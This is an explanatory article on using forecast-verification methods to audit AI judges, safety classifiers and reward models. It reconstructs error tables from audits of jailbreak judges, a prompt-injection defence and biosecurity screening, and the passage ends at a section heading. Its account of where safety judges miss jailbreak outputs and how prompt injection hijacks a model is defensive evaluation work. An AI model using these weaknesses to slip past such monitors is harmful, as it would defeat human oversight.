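# Decomposing the errors of AI judges, safety classifiers and reward models with the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes

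## Verdicts as forecasts: the joint distribution and its two factorizations

Forecast verification compares forecasts with what happened, to learn how good the forecasts are and where they go wrong. Meteorologists developed many of its methods to check forecasts of rain, temperature and tornadoes. The same methods fit AI systems whose whole output is a judgment about a piece of text, because people can check the judgment against a trusted label much as they check a rain forecast against a rain gauge.

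An AI judge is a large language model that grades answers, usually ones that another model wrote. A safety classifier flags prompts or responses that break a rule, for instance by explaining how to build a weapon. A reward model gives a response a score meant to track how much people would like it, and developers train other models to produce responses that score high.

Researchers use AI judges far more often than they check them. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 conference papers on language generation and found AI judges in 46% of those from 2025, compared with less than 1% of those from before 2023. In 2025, 16% of the papers compared the judge with human evaluation. A judge's errors matter because they bias the scores of the models it grades, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

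### Why a verdict is a forecast

A forecast here is a statement about an outcome, made without seeing that outcome, that can be checked afterwards. For a safety classifier, the outcome might be a human moderator's ruling on the same text. For a judge that grades answers, it is an expert's grade, and for a reward model, it can be a person's choice between two responses.

Verdicts closely match forecasts in form. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) defines a judge as a function that takes a question and an answer and returns 1 to label the answer correct or 0 to label it incorrect. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, reads a weather service's flat yes or no as a "completely confident" probability forecast, so "rain today" means rain with probability 1. On this reading, a classifier's bare label is a probability forecast that is always 0 or 1. Systems that output values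 in between fit even more directly. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, point out that "probabilistic classifier" and "confidence score" are other names for a probability forecast of a yes/no event. A reward model's raw score fits less directly because it need not lie between 0 and 1. Somebody has to map it to a probability before applying the parts of the theory that need one.

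A classifier's verdict can be analyzed as a forecast even though the text is already harmful or harmless when the classifier reads it. The calculations require only a verdict and an outcome for each case, and the meteorologists' guide, *Forecast verification*, recommends its methods for estimates as well as forecasts.

The analogy is weaker for outcomes. Rain gauges also make errors, but according to the guide, verifiers mostly ignore them, which is safe when they are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. We often can't assume that errors in human labels are that small. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) notes that experts may read the same item differently, and concludes that a judge should predict the distribution of their labels instead of a single label. This fits the forecasting view, in which 70% is the right forecast if seven in ten experts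 would call a text harmful. An audit with one human label per item will therefore count some disagreements among people as the judge's errors.

The vocabulary comes partly from meteorology and partly from medical testing, which often have different names for the same quantity. For example, sensitivity in medical testing is the same as hit rate in meteorology and recall in machine learning.

| Term | Meaning |
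|---|---|
| Verdict (forecast), f | What the judge, classifier or reward model outputs for a case: a label or a score |
| Outcome, x | The label that serves to check the verdict, usually a human judgment: 1 if the property is present, 0 if not |
| Audit set | The cases that carry both a verdict and a trusted outcome label; many papers call it a calibration set, some a golden set |
| Joint distribution, p(f, x) | The share of cases that fall on each combination of verdict and outcome |
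| Base rate (prevalence) | The share of cases whose outcome is 1 |
| Calibration-refinement factorization | p(f, x) split by verdict: how often each verdict is right, and how often the system gives it |
| Likelihood-base-rate factorization | p(f, x) split by outcome: how the system judges each true class, and how common each class is |
| Sensitivity | The share of true positives (cases with outcome 1) that the system judges correctly |
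| Specificity | The share of true negatives (cases with outcome 0) that the system judges correctly |
| False-positive rate | The share of true negatives that the system flags; 1 minus specificity |
| Precision | The share of flagged cases that are truly positive |
| Youden's J | Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1: 0 for a judge that cannot tell the classes apart, 1 for a perfect one |
| Brier score | The mean squared difference between a probability forecast and the 0-or-1 outcome; lower is better |
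| Reliability term | The part of the Brier score due to stated probabilities differing from observed frequencies; lower is better |
| Resolution | How far outcome frequencies differ from one verdict to another; higher is better |
| Discrimination | How far the average verdict differs between the true classes; higher is better |

### Two judges and one number

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compare two safety judges on the same 1,000 cases, 83 of which are violations. The data are proprietary, but the team, mostly at Meta, published the counts.

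| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged (true positives) | 63 | 47 |
| Violations missed (false negatives) | 20 | 36 |
| Harmless responses flagged (false positives) | 133 | 69 |
| Harmless responses passed (true negatives) | 784 | 848 |

Judge A is right 847 times and Judge B 895 times, so their accuracies are 84.7% and 89.5% (calculated here from the counts, as are the other derived figures for A and B below). A program that never flags anything would be more accurate than either judge, at 91.7%, because it would be right on all 917 harmless responses.

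A high percentage correct can mislead when the event is rare, as meteorologists found in 1884. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Finley had forecast a tornado 100 times and been right 28 times, and he had missed 23 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred. His forecasts still had some value that the percentage correct didn't show, since 28 hits in 100 is far more than chance would give for so rare an event.

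A table of two verdicts by two outcomes has four cells that must add up to the total, so three numbers are free to vary. Accuracy is only one number. Suppose an auditor also knows the base rate, 83 violations in 1,000, and knows that a judge has Judge B's accuracy of 89.5%. The judge has then made 105 errors, but the auditor still can't tell how many of them are missed violations. It could be any number from 0 to 83, so 84 different tables fit. At the same accuracy, a judge could catch every violation and wrongly flag 105 harmless responses, or it could miss all 83 violations and wrongly flag 22 harmless responses, in which case nobody would use it.

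The share of agreement leaves out more of the table as the number of labels grows. With K possible verdicts and L possible outcomes, the table has KL − 1 free numbers, and the share of agreement is still only one of them. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a language model sorted faulty fields in bibliography entries into fabricated, partially correct and substituted (copied from some other real source), and a human annotator relabelled 521 of them. The two agreed on 419, or 80.4%. The table has eight free numbers, and the 80.4% doesn't determine how the other 102 fields are divided among the six cells for disagreement. If the judge had called most of them fabricated where the human saw a partial match, it would overstate how often models invent references, and the reverse errors would lead it to understate this. Most of the disagreements came from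 two recurring patterns, one in classifying the type of entry and the other in DOIs (the permanent identifiers of papers), where a preprint and its published version differ.

The table grows again when the forecasts are scores. Brown describes forecasters who could choose among 13 probabilities for a yes/no event, which gives a table with 26 cells and 25 free parameters.

### The joint distribution

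*A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) proposes treating the table as the basic object and every score as a summary of it. Dividing each count by the number of cases turns the table into the joint distribution p(f, x). Judge A's entries are 0.063, 0.020, 0.133 and 0.784.

Brooks and Doswell (1996) state in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification* that the joint distribution holds all the information relevant to forecast quality that does not depend on time. A score that averages over cases depends only on how many cases are in each cell of this distribution, because two cases with the same verdict and the same outcome always contribute the same amount. For example, accuracy gives each case 1 if f equals x and 0 otherwise, and the Brier score gives each case (f − x)². Precision, sensitivity and Youden's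 J also depend only on the cell counts, because they are ratios of cell totals or sums of such ratios.

The table leaves out everything else about the cases. If a classifier got worse in March, or does well in English and badly in Thai, a single pooled table won't show it. *Forecast verification* warns that pooling can hide such differences in performance. The remedy is to make a separate table for each month or language, provided that each table still has enough cases.

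A joint distribution is hard to read as it stands, and Murphy and Winkler's second step was to factor it. Any joint distribution splits into a conditional distribution and a marginal one, and it does so in two ways. The calibration-refinement factorization starts from the verdict:

p(f, x) = p(f) × p(x | f)

The likelihood-base-rate factorization starts from the outcome:

p(f, x) = p(x) × p(f | x)

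The bar means "given", so p(x | f) is the distribution of outcomes among cases that received verdict f. Both lines restate the definition of conditional probability, and either can be checked on one cell. Judge A flagged 63 violations, or 0.063 of all responses. Grouped by verdict, Judge A flagged 196 responses, a share of 0.196, and 63 of them, or 0.321, were violations. Grouped by outcome, 83 responses were violations, a share of 0.083, and Judge A flagged 63 of them, or 0.759. Both products, 0.196 × 0.321 and 0.083 × 0.759, come to 0.063.

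The four factors are useful to different people. A moderator reviewing a flagged response needs p(x | f), the chance that the response is a real violation, which is about one in three for Judge A. Whoever pays the moderators needs p(f), because it determines how many flags there are to review. Judge A flags 196 of every thousand responses, and Judge B flags 116. For a system that outputs probabilities, p(f) also shows how far the scores spread toward 0 and 1 rather than clustering in the middle. Murphy and Winkler called this spread refinement, and many later writers call it sharpness.

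Someone worried about missed violations wants p(f | x), which describes separately how the system treats real violations and how it treats harmless text. The remaining factor, p(x), is the base rate. It depends on the cases, not the judge, so A and B share it. Accuracy still depends heavily on the base rate, which is why the program that never flags anything can be accurate when violations are rare.

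The two factorizations contain the same information, since their products are equal, but they can leave quite different impressions. Brooks and Doswell verified 590 forecasts of the day's high temperature in Oklahoma City, recast as forecasts of the change from the day before. Judged by p(x | f), the forecasts seemed to understate large changes only somewhat. The understatement looked much more serious in p(f | x), which starts from the days when the temperature had actually jumped or plunged. Brooks and Doswell suspect that forecasters had neglected p(f | x) because people think of verification as seeing what happens after a forecast. An auditor of a safety classifier who reads only the flagged cases neglects it too, and never sees the violations the classifier missed.

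*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) repeats Murphy and Winkler's point that forecasts can discriminate perfectly between events and non-events and still be uncalibrated. For example, if a classifier gives every violation a score of 0.6 and every harmless text a score of 0.5, a threshold between the two sorts the texts without error. But anyone who takes 0.5 to mean an even chance of harm is badly misled, because none of those texts is harmful. Conversely, a classifier that gives every text in the two-judge example a score of 0.083 matches the observed frequency exactly but is useless for deciding which text to remove. Relabelling the scores fixes the first classifier but can't help the second, because all its scores are the same.

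### One score or the whole table

Much of this was already in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the field's best-known score. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had learned to game the verification system by forecasting something other than what they believed. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so. The mean squared difference between probability and outcome has this property, because forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. (Brier added up the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so his score ran from 0 to 2. The usual version for yes/no events today is half of that.) He wrote that agreement between stated and observed probabilities was not enough, and that one also had to know how often the forecaster used each probability, since the most useful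 forecasts are those near the extremes. In later notation, he was asking for p(f) as well as p(x | f).

In 1973 Allan Murphy split the Brier score into reliability, resolution and a term for the uncertainty of the events themselves. This split is still in use. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to forecasts by groups of language-model agents. The 1987 framework is more general because it covers any kind of forecast and is not tied to one score. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1992) applied the framework to the US National Weather Service's rain forecasts. Those forecasts were fairly well calibrated, unbiased and skillful, but somewhat lacking in refinement, resolution and discrimination. The stated percentages roughly matched how often it rained, but the forecasters did not separate wet days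 from dry ones as sharply as one would like. A single average score could have been used to rank the forecasters, but not to identify what they needed to improve.

Brooks and Doswell call the two styles measures-oriented and distributions-oriented. They clearly favor the second, and cite Brier's 1948 warning against "the search for and insistence upon a single index". Murphy and Wilks (1998) likewise complain in *A case study of the use of statistical models in forecast verification* that the traditional approach of computing one or a very few quantities discards much of the information about forecast quality.

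One argument against using the full joint distribution is that it can require far more data than is available. The temperature changes in Oklahoma City covered 73 possible values, so a complete comparison of two forecasting systems would have meant estimating 389,016 numbers from 590 days of data. Brooks and Doswell reduced this to 120 by grouping the changes into 11 bins and evaluating one system at a time. An AI audit has the same problem if it has a few hundred human labels and a judge that scores from 1 to 100.

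Even when two judges give only yes-or-no verdicts, their separate published tables don't supply enough numbers to compare them fully. A full record of A's verdict, B's verdict and the outcome has 2 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 7 free numbers, and the two tables, which share a base rate, supply 5. The missing two measure how far the judges' verdicts overlap, one on violations and the other on harmless text. The published counts are consistent with judge B catching all 20 of the violations that A missed, or none of them. This hardly matters for choosing one judge, but it matters a lot for deciding whether to run both.

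The other argument for a single score, made by Collot and colleagues, is that somebody has to choose a judge, and a table doesn't rank them. When one judge has the higher sensitivity and another the higher specificity, as here, they think a pair of numbers can be ambiguous. They recommend balanced accuracy, a rescaled Youden's J, and by that measure they prefer Judge A. They also advise looking at the underlying table, because a judge with the better J can still raise more false alarms than a particular user can tolerate.

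The choice between the judges depends on how much worse the user considers a missed violation than a false alarm. On these 1,000 cases, Judge A catches 16 more violations than Judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, four for each extra catch. B has higher accuracy, which weights all errors equally. A is the better choice if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, and B is better if the ratio is below four. The ratio would presumably be far above four for a platform that screens for instructions to make weapons, but it might well be below four for a forum that removes rude comments and pays a person to review every flag.

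## Building the table of verdicts and outcomes

The counts for Judges A and B were already sorted into four cells. To sort raw logs the same way, an auditor has to decide what counts as a flag, whose label to use as the outcome, and which cases to label. These decisions can change the measured error rates more than replacing the judge would. Readers of other teams' audits often have to reconstruct the counts as well, because many papers report only a few rates.

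### Coding the verdict

Many systems give more than two verdicts. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited CASCADE, their own defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a text to hijack the AI model reading it. CASCADE allows a text, denies it, or refers it to a person. They ran it on 5,000 texts, 3,479 malicious and 1,521 benign. A run without the optional AI review stage gave these counts (added up here from the audit's tables, with the shares calculated here):

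| Verdict | Malicious | Benign | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 182 | 1,343 | 11.9% |
| Referred to a person | 3,269 | 155 | 95.5% |
| Denied | 28 | 23 | 54.9% |

If a referral counts as a flag, CASCADE wrongly flagged 178 of the 1,521 benign texts, a false-positive rate of 11.70%, and its sensitivity was 94.77%. If only a denial counts, the same run has a false-positive rate of 1.51% and a sensitivity of 0.80%.

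A vendor could even combine the better figure from each pair. If the people who receive the referrals always decide correctly, the whole system, people included, stops 94.77% of attacks and blocks only 1.51% of benign texts. But it sends 68.5% of all texts to a person. Neither two-by-two table shows this referral rate, which would rule the system out for most uses, according to the audit.

Merging rows also hides a fault in the system. Denial is the harsher verdict, but denied texts were much less likely to be malicious than referred ones. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş traced all 23 wrongful denials to a component that should have checked the system's outputs for leaked credentials. It instead checked the first 100 characters of the input and reacted to words such as "password", which led the system to deny, for example, a question about resetting a forgotten password.

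Switching on the AI review stage moved 1,492 texts from "referred" to "denied", 1,443 of them malicious. The review queue shrank from 68.5% to 38.6% of texts, and the share of benign texts denied outright rose from 1.51% to 4.73%. But if referred and denied texts both count as flagged, the runs with and without the stage have identical two-by-two tables. An auditor should therefore give each possible output its own row, merge rows only afterwards, and state the rule for merging them.

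A judge's refusal to answer needs a row too. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, asked language models to screen 200 biological sequences, 100 of them safe stand-ins for toxins and 100 benign. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a verdict on 29 of the toxin stand-ins and 82 of the benign sequences. The published rates imply that it flagged 11 of the 29 and none of the 82, so its score depends heavily on what happens to the refusals (the middle row is calculated here):

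| Treatment of refusals | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped from the table | 38% | 0% |
| Counted as passes | 11% | 0% |
| Counted as flags | 82% | 18% |

Of the 89 refusals, 71 were on toxin stand-ins, so a refusal was itself a fairly good sign of a toxin. Dropping the refusals would lose that information, though it would have been harmless had the judge refused both classes at the same rate. It makes sense to code a refusal as a flag if the surrounding software blocks the request when the judge refuses, and as a pass if the software lets the request through.

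Ali and colleagues captured no response from DeepSeek-v4-flash for 65 of the 200 sequences and recorded these as missing calls, separate from refusals. Missing calls are gaps in the data that the auditor can often fill by running the judge again.

### Choosing the outcome

An auditor also has to decide what the right answer was. Human labels often come on a scale, and where the auditor sets the cutoff affects every error rate. *Intent Laundering* (2026), a study of safety datasets, counts a response that its experts rated "moderately unsafe" as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of the judges used to score jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules), counts partial compliance as harmful. If a judge flags borderline responses, those flags would count as false alarms under a cutoff like the first and as correct under one like the second.

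In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) measured what share of the security rules developers had written for the coding agent Claude Code had a matching built-in control. The result depended on the definition of a match. The share was 14.3% when a control only had to reach the right command or file, and 4.4% when it had to cover the whole rule.

The outcomes in the table also depend on how the labels of several annotators are combined. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), an error counts as present only if both annotators flag it. Every case on which they disagree becomes a negative, so a judge that flags an error there gets a false positive. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in 51%.

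**Label noise.** People mislabel some cases even when the definition is clear. Suppose a judge and a human are each right 90% of the time in both classes, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. Both are wrong in another 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and they agree on these too because there are only two labels. The measured agreement is therefore 82%, although the judge is 90% accurate. A perfect judge would agree with the human labels 90% of the time.

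In this example, the human was wrong in half of the disagreements. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found such a case when they read eight of CASCADE's false positives. Their corpus inherited its labels from other collections, and one text labeled "benign" explicitly asked for software to take over a vehicle's controls.

Label noise does more damage when positives are rare. In a set of 1,000 cases with 100 positives, a human who is 90% accurate correctly labels 90 of the positives and wrongly labels 90 of the 900 negatives as positive, so half of the 180 positive labels are false. A judge that is also 90% accurate flags 81 of the 90 real positives and 9 of the 90 false ones. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 90/180, or 50%, although its true sensitivity is 90%. Overall agreement is still 82%, which doesn't reveal the problem.

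The judge's and the human's errors may also be correlated, for example if a confident tone fools both. If each errs on 10% of cases and both err on a fraction c of all cases, they agree on 0.8 + 2c of all cases. Agreement is 80% if they share no errors, 90% if they share half and 100% if they share all of them, while the judge's accuracy stays at 90%. High agreement can therefore reflect shared mistakes, which an auditor who rechecks only the disagreements will never find.

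**Human–human agreement.** Return to independent errors and suppose an audit reports only that a judge agreed with its human labels 82% of the time. The judge might be perfect and the human right 82% of the time, or the reverse, or both might be right 90% of the time. Having a second person label the same cases helps to separate these possibilities. Two people who are each right with probability a, and err independently, agree on a² + (1 − a)² of the cases. Once that gives a value for a, the judge's accuracy follows from its agreement A with a single person:

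accuracy of judge = (A + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports both figures for a judge that looks for rubric violations in model responses. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9% of 90 comparisons, and the judge agreed with individual annotators on 86.7% of 180. If errors were independent, the annotators were right about 94% of the time and the judge about 92% (calculated here). With samples this small, the two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

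This kind of comparison became well known in 2023 with MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other, according to Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. More recently, *Chain of Risk* (2026) checked judges that rate how unsafe a model's reasoning and responses are, *What Users Cannot See* (2026) checked judges of emotional support, and *Ask or Answer* (2026) checked a judge of replies to health misinformation. Some of these papers report kappa or Scott's pi, which measure agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

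| Audit | Measure | Human with human | Judge with human | Whom the judge is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Agreement | 88.9% | 86.7% | Individual annotators |
| *Chain of Risk*, final responses | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.82 | Individual annotators |
| *Intent Laundering*, safety labels | Agreement | 82% | 90% | Majority of three experts |
| *What Users Cannot See*, "Endorse" ratings | Kappa | 0.40 | 0.63 and 0.65 (two judges) | Mean of two experts |
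| *Ask or Answer* | Scott's pi | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.55 | Mean of three annotators |

The last column is needed to interpret the other two. In *Intent Laundering*, the judge agrees with the majority of three experts on 90% of cases, while one expert agrees with another on 82%. A majority makes fewer mistakes than its members, so a judge only as good as one expert would still score above 82%. If experts who agree on 82% of cases are each right 90% of the time, a majority of three is right 97.2% of the time, and such a judge would match it on 87.8% of cases (calculated here). The judge's 90% comes from 100 responses and has an interval of 83% to 95%, which includes 87.8%, so it is not evidence that the judge is better than an expert. *What Users Cannot See* gives the same warning about its own figures.

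The judge's result in *Ask or Answer* is worse than it looks, because comparing the judge with an average across people gave it an advantage, and it still agreed less well than the people did with each other. *Chain of Risk* compares the judge with individuals, so averaging doesn't explain its higher agreement. The judge may be more consistent than a typical annotator, or it may make the mistakes that annotators tend to share.

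Raw agreement is especially uninformative when positives are rare. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) applied two automated criteria for unsafe responses to the same outputs. The criteria agreed on 98.8% of them, but kappa was only 0.387. If the two criteria flagged equally often, only about a quarter of the responses flagged by either were flagged by both (calculated here from these figures).

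Some disagreement between graders reflects defensible readings of the rules rather than noise. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three trained examiners grade 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions, and gave the same material to language models. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among a panel of three models. The whole gap came from one question, where the official grading rules don't cover a correct conclusion that omits a decisive statute. Two examiners gave such answers high marks and the third gave low ones. Of 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the third examiner's. Using the majority's marks as labels would count the third examiner's defensible reading as a series of errors, and would make the models' agreement with each other look like accuracy.

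One remedy is to compare the judge with each person separately. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) did this with two clinicians and found all four of its judges more lenient than the stricter clinician. An auditor who can't have every item labelled twice can at least have a random sample labelled twice. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) had nine reviewers label 40 responses and then one reviewer label the rest of its 859. Reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict of "unsafe", but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two judgments it is based on. Forty responses is a small sample, but it is enough to show that those two labels deserve less trust than the final one.

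### Choosing the cases to label

Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 messages and flags 500. Reviewers label all 500 and find that 400 are harmful. They also label 500 randomly picked messages from the 99,500 unflagged ones and find one that is harmful. Pooling the 1,000 labels gives a recall (sensitivity) of 400/401, or 99.8%.

But each unflagged message in the sample stands for 99,500/500 = 199 messages, so the single miss stands for about 199 misses. Weighted recall is 400/(400 + 199), or about 67%.

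The 99.8% suffers from verification bias, which arises when a case's verdict affects its chance of getting a trusted label. The term comes from medicine, where doctors order an expensive definitive test mainly for patients whose screening test was positive. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. In the terms used here, it rebuilds the table with the calibration-refinement factorization:

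p(f, x) = p(f), counted over all cases × p(x | f), estimated from the labelled cases

Weighting by verdict works because choosing cases by their verdict doesn't change p(x | f), as long as reviewers choose at random among cases with the same verdict. Precision, 80% in the example, therefore doesn't need weights. The selection does distort p(f | x), which sensitivity and specificity depend on. If the reviewers had picked unflagged messages that users complained about, p(x | f) would be wrong too, and weighting by verdict couldn't correct it.

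Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still very uncertain. Finding one harmful message in 500 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.005% to 1.1% for the rate of harmful messages among those not flagged. Across 99,500 unflagged messages, that is between 5 and about 1,100 misses, so recall could be roughly 27% to 99%. If the reviewers had labelled 5,000 unflagged messages and found ten harmful ones, the recall estimate would still be 67%, but the interval would be about 52% to 81%.

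Yan's study has the same structure with real data. A language model sorted 4,661 passages, judging 3,791 to be unrelated to security, 726 to be security rules with no matching control, and 144 to be security rules with one. Two security practitioners then labelled 60 passages from each group. The published rates imply that they found six security rules among the 60 passages the model had called unrelated, and each of those six represents about 63 passages. Counting all labelled passages equally would put the model's recall at about 95% (calculated here). Yan weights each passage by the number it represents and reports a recall of 67.2%, with an interval of 52% to 87%.

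The intervals above also assume that the cases are independent, and near-copies are not. Ali and colleagues tested their own screening system on 288 legitimate research plans, and it refused none. If the plans were independent, the refusal rate would be below 1.03% with 95% confidence. But all 288 came from three templates, and 280 of them differed only in the name of a gene. Ali and colleagues also report the upper limit for three independent cases, which is 63.2%.

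Copies can shift the rates as well as the intervals. About two thirds of CASCADE's test texts consisted of another text inside one of five fixed wrappers, and the wrapper alone revealed whether the text was malicious. With referrals counted as flags, restricting the test to the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers raised the false-positive rate from 11.70% to 21.13% and lowered sensitivity from 94.77% to 85.84%.

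*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how the choice of cases determines what a result means. Its main finding is that safety judges perform only slightly better than a coin toss on the outputs of jailbreak attacks. The team ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. It then scored all outputs with StrongREJECT, a judge that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1, and had people label only those that scored above 0.5. The team did this to limit costs. Some attacks make up to 10,000 attempts per request, and most fail, so labelling unflagged outputs would have used up the budget on obvious refusals.

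The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless outputs, which makes 22% of the 6,642 outputs harmful. However, it lists 78% beside the harmful count and 22% beside the harmless count. The error is almost certainly in the percentages, because the paper also reports that human ratings become less frequent from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful).

StrongREJECT's corrected precision on this collection was 22%, so nearly four in five of its alarms were false. The human standard for harm was broad enough to include partial compliance and instructions that wouldn't work, and a narrower standard would have lowered the precision further. The 22% depends on the mix of attacks and models, which the team partly set by collecting at least 105 outputs for each combination.

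The near-chance result concerns four other judges, which the team tested on a subset of 2,746 labelled outputs, half harmful and half harmless. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark, was right 45% of the time on direct requests to one model and 58% on those to another. Changing the thresholds didn't help much. For one of the models, the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 50%.

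StrongREJECT had already flagged every output in the test, so these figures measure how much a second judge adds. The second judge could barely separate StrongREJECT's true alarms from its false ones. This matters for anyone who uses one judge to filter another's flags, or who measures an attack that retries until a judge flags an output.

The figures don't show that the judges guess on jailbreak outputs in general. Suppose there are 10,000 outputs, and 9,000 are plain refusals that any judge passes correctly. The first judge flags the other 1,000 and is right about half of them. The second judge decides those 1,000 by coin toss, so it is right on 50% of the flagged outputs but 95% of all outputs. Nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT passed, so we can't estimate from the audit's data how closely the real judges match this example, or what StrongREJECT's sensitivity is.

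Bad labels are unlikely to explain the result. Hired annotators produced 4,272 of the labels, and when the team reviewed 90 of their assignments, it agreed with 95%. If 5% of the labels in each class were wrong, a perfect judge would still score about 90% on the balanced subset (calculated here). Label errors may partly explain why the judges tend to fail together. Three of the judges' accuracy fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on outputs where all the other judges were wrong. A wrong human label would also produce this pattern, because it makes every judge that was right look wrong.

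Mu (2026) got much better results from some of the same tools in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. On 400 human-labelled responses that included refusals, the HarmBench classifier was right 88.3% of the time. StrongREJECT scored 89.5%, but Mu used a version that prompts a general model, while the Coin Flip audit used the fine-tuned model.

Refusals account for only part of the contrast. On a separate set of 330 responses without refusals, StrongREJECT was right 93.0% of the time, while labeling every attack a failure would have been right 77.9% of the time. Selecting outputs by a judge's own flags is a much stricter filter than removing refusals, and it probably explains much of the remaining contrast. The two studies also used different attacks and target models, so it's hard to say how much the selection explains.

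### Recovering the table from published rates

When a paper prints only rates, the reader can often reconstruct the counts. Mu reports that a judge from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, had an accuracy of 85.5% and a precision of 64.7% on the 330 responses, of which 73 were successful jailbreaks. An accuracy of 85.5% means 48 errors. If the judge caught t of the 73 jailbreaks, it missed 73 − t, and the precision implies about 0.546t false alarms. The misses and false alarms must add up to 48, so t is 55. The table is therefore 55 hits, 18 misses, 30 false alarms and 227 correct passes. As a check, these counts also reproduce the printed F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) of 69.6%, which the calculation did not use.

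Some sets of rates don't contain enough information to reconstruct the table. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automated evaluator with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The evaluator and the labels agreed on 89.0% of attempts, and the false-positive rate was 2.3%. The share of true jailbreaks that the evaluator missed ranged from 11.4% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology. These rates are consistent with anywhere from about 170 to about 570 true jailbreaks overall (calculated here), so reconstructing the table also requires the actual number.

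Even a full table can come with the wrong rate beside it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, present a defence for AI models that take spoken input. They checked their judge against human labels on 500 responses:

| | Human: unsafe | Human: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 183 | 43 |
| Judge: safe | 3 | 271 |

The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe responses, a false-negative rate of 1.6%. The paper reports 0.6% because it divides by all 500 responses, including 314 safe ones in which there was no violation to miss. The judge's main weakness is false positives. It flagged 43 of the 314 safe responses, or 13.7%. In all 43, the model had refused and then added related but harmless material, such as advice on prevention. The paper's kappa of 0.811 measures agreement between the judge and the human labels, and there is no figure for agreement between the humans.

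The same mistake has larger consequences in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025), which tested three leading models on harmful requests in English and Hausa. Two experts checked the judge's verdicts on 270 responses. The paper reports 86.7% agreement (234 responses), 94.4% precision, a 3.7% false-positive rate and a 9.6% false-negative rate, and says the false-negative rate represents 26 missed violations.

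Twenty-six is 9.6% of 270, so the denominator must be all the responses and not just the unsafe ones. The total number of disagreements is 36, which leaves 10 false alarms, and 10 is 3.7% of 270. With 10 false alarms, a precision of 94.4% requires between 167 and 170 correct flags. The printed kappa of 0.692 fits only 167. The whole table (reconstructed here) is then:

| | Human: unsafe | Human: safe |
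|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 167 | 10 |
| Judge: safe | 26 | 67 |

The judge missed 26 of 193 unsafe responses (13.5%) and wrongly flagged 10 of 77 safe ones (13.0%). Both rates would stay between 13% and 14% with any of the other possible counts. The judge wrongly flagged about one safe response in eight, although the paper concludes from the 3.7% it reports that the judge is "rarely too strict". That figure is small mainly because safe responses were a minority of the sample.

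The reconstruction also casts doubt on the reported kappa of 0.692. The paper presents it as the agreement between its two experts, but this table gives exactly the same value for the agreement between the judge and the human labels. If the paper reported the judge's kappa by mistake, it has no figure for how well the experts agreed, and a reader can't tell how many of the 36 disagreements were errors by the judge.

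## Splitting the error by verdict: calibration and refinement

Each row of an audit table contains a verdict, the number of cases that received it, and the share of those cases whose outcome was 1. These numbers are enough to split the Brier score into the three parts that Murphy identified in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The reliability term comes from verdicts with the wrong probability attached, and a developer can remove it by relabelling them. Low resolution means the judge gives the same verdict to cases that should get different ones, and relabelling can't fix that. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate.

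### Deriving the three terms

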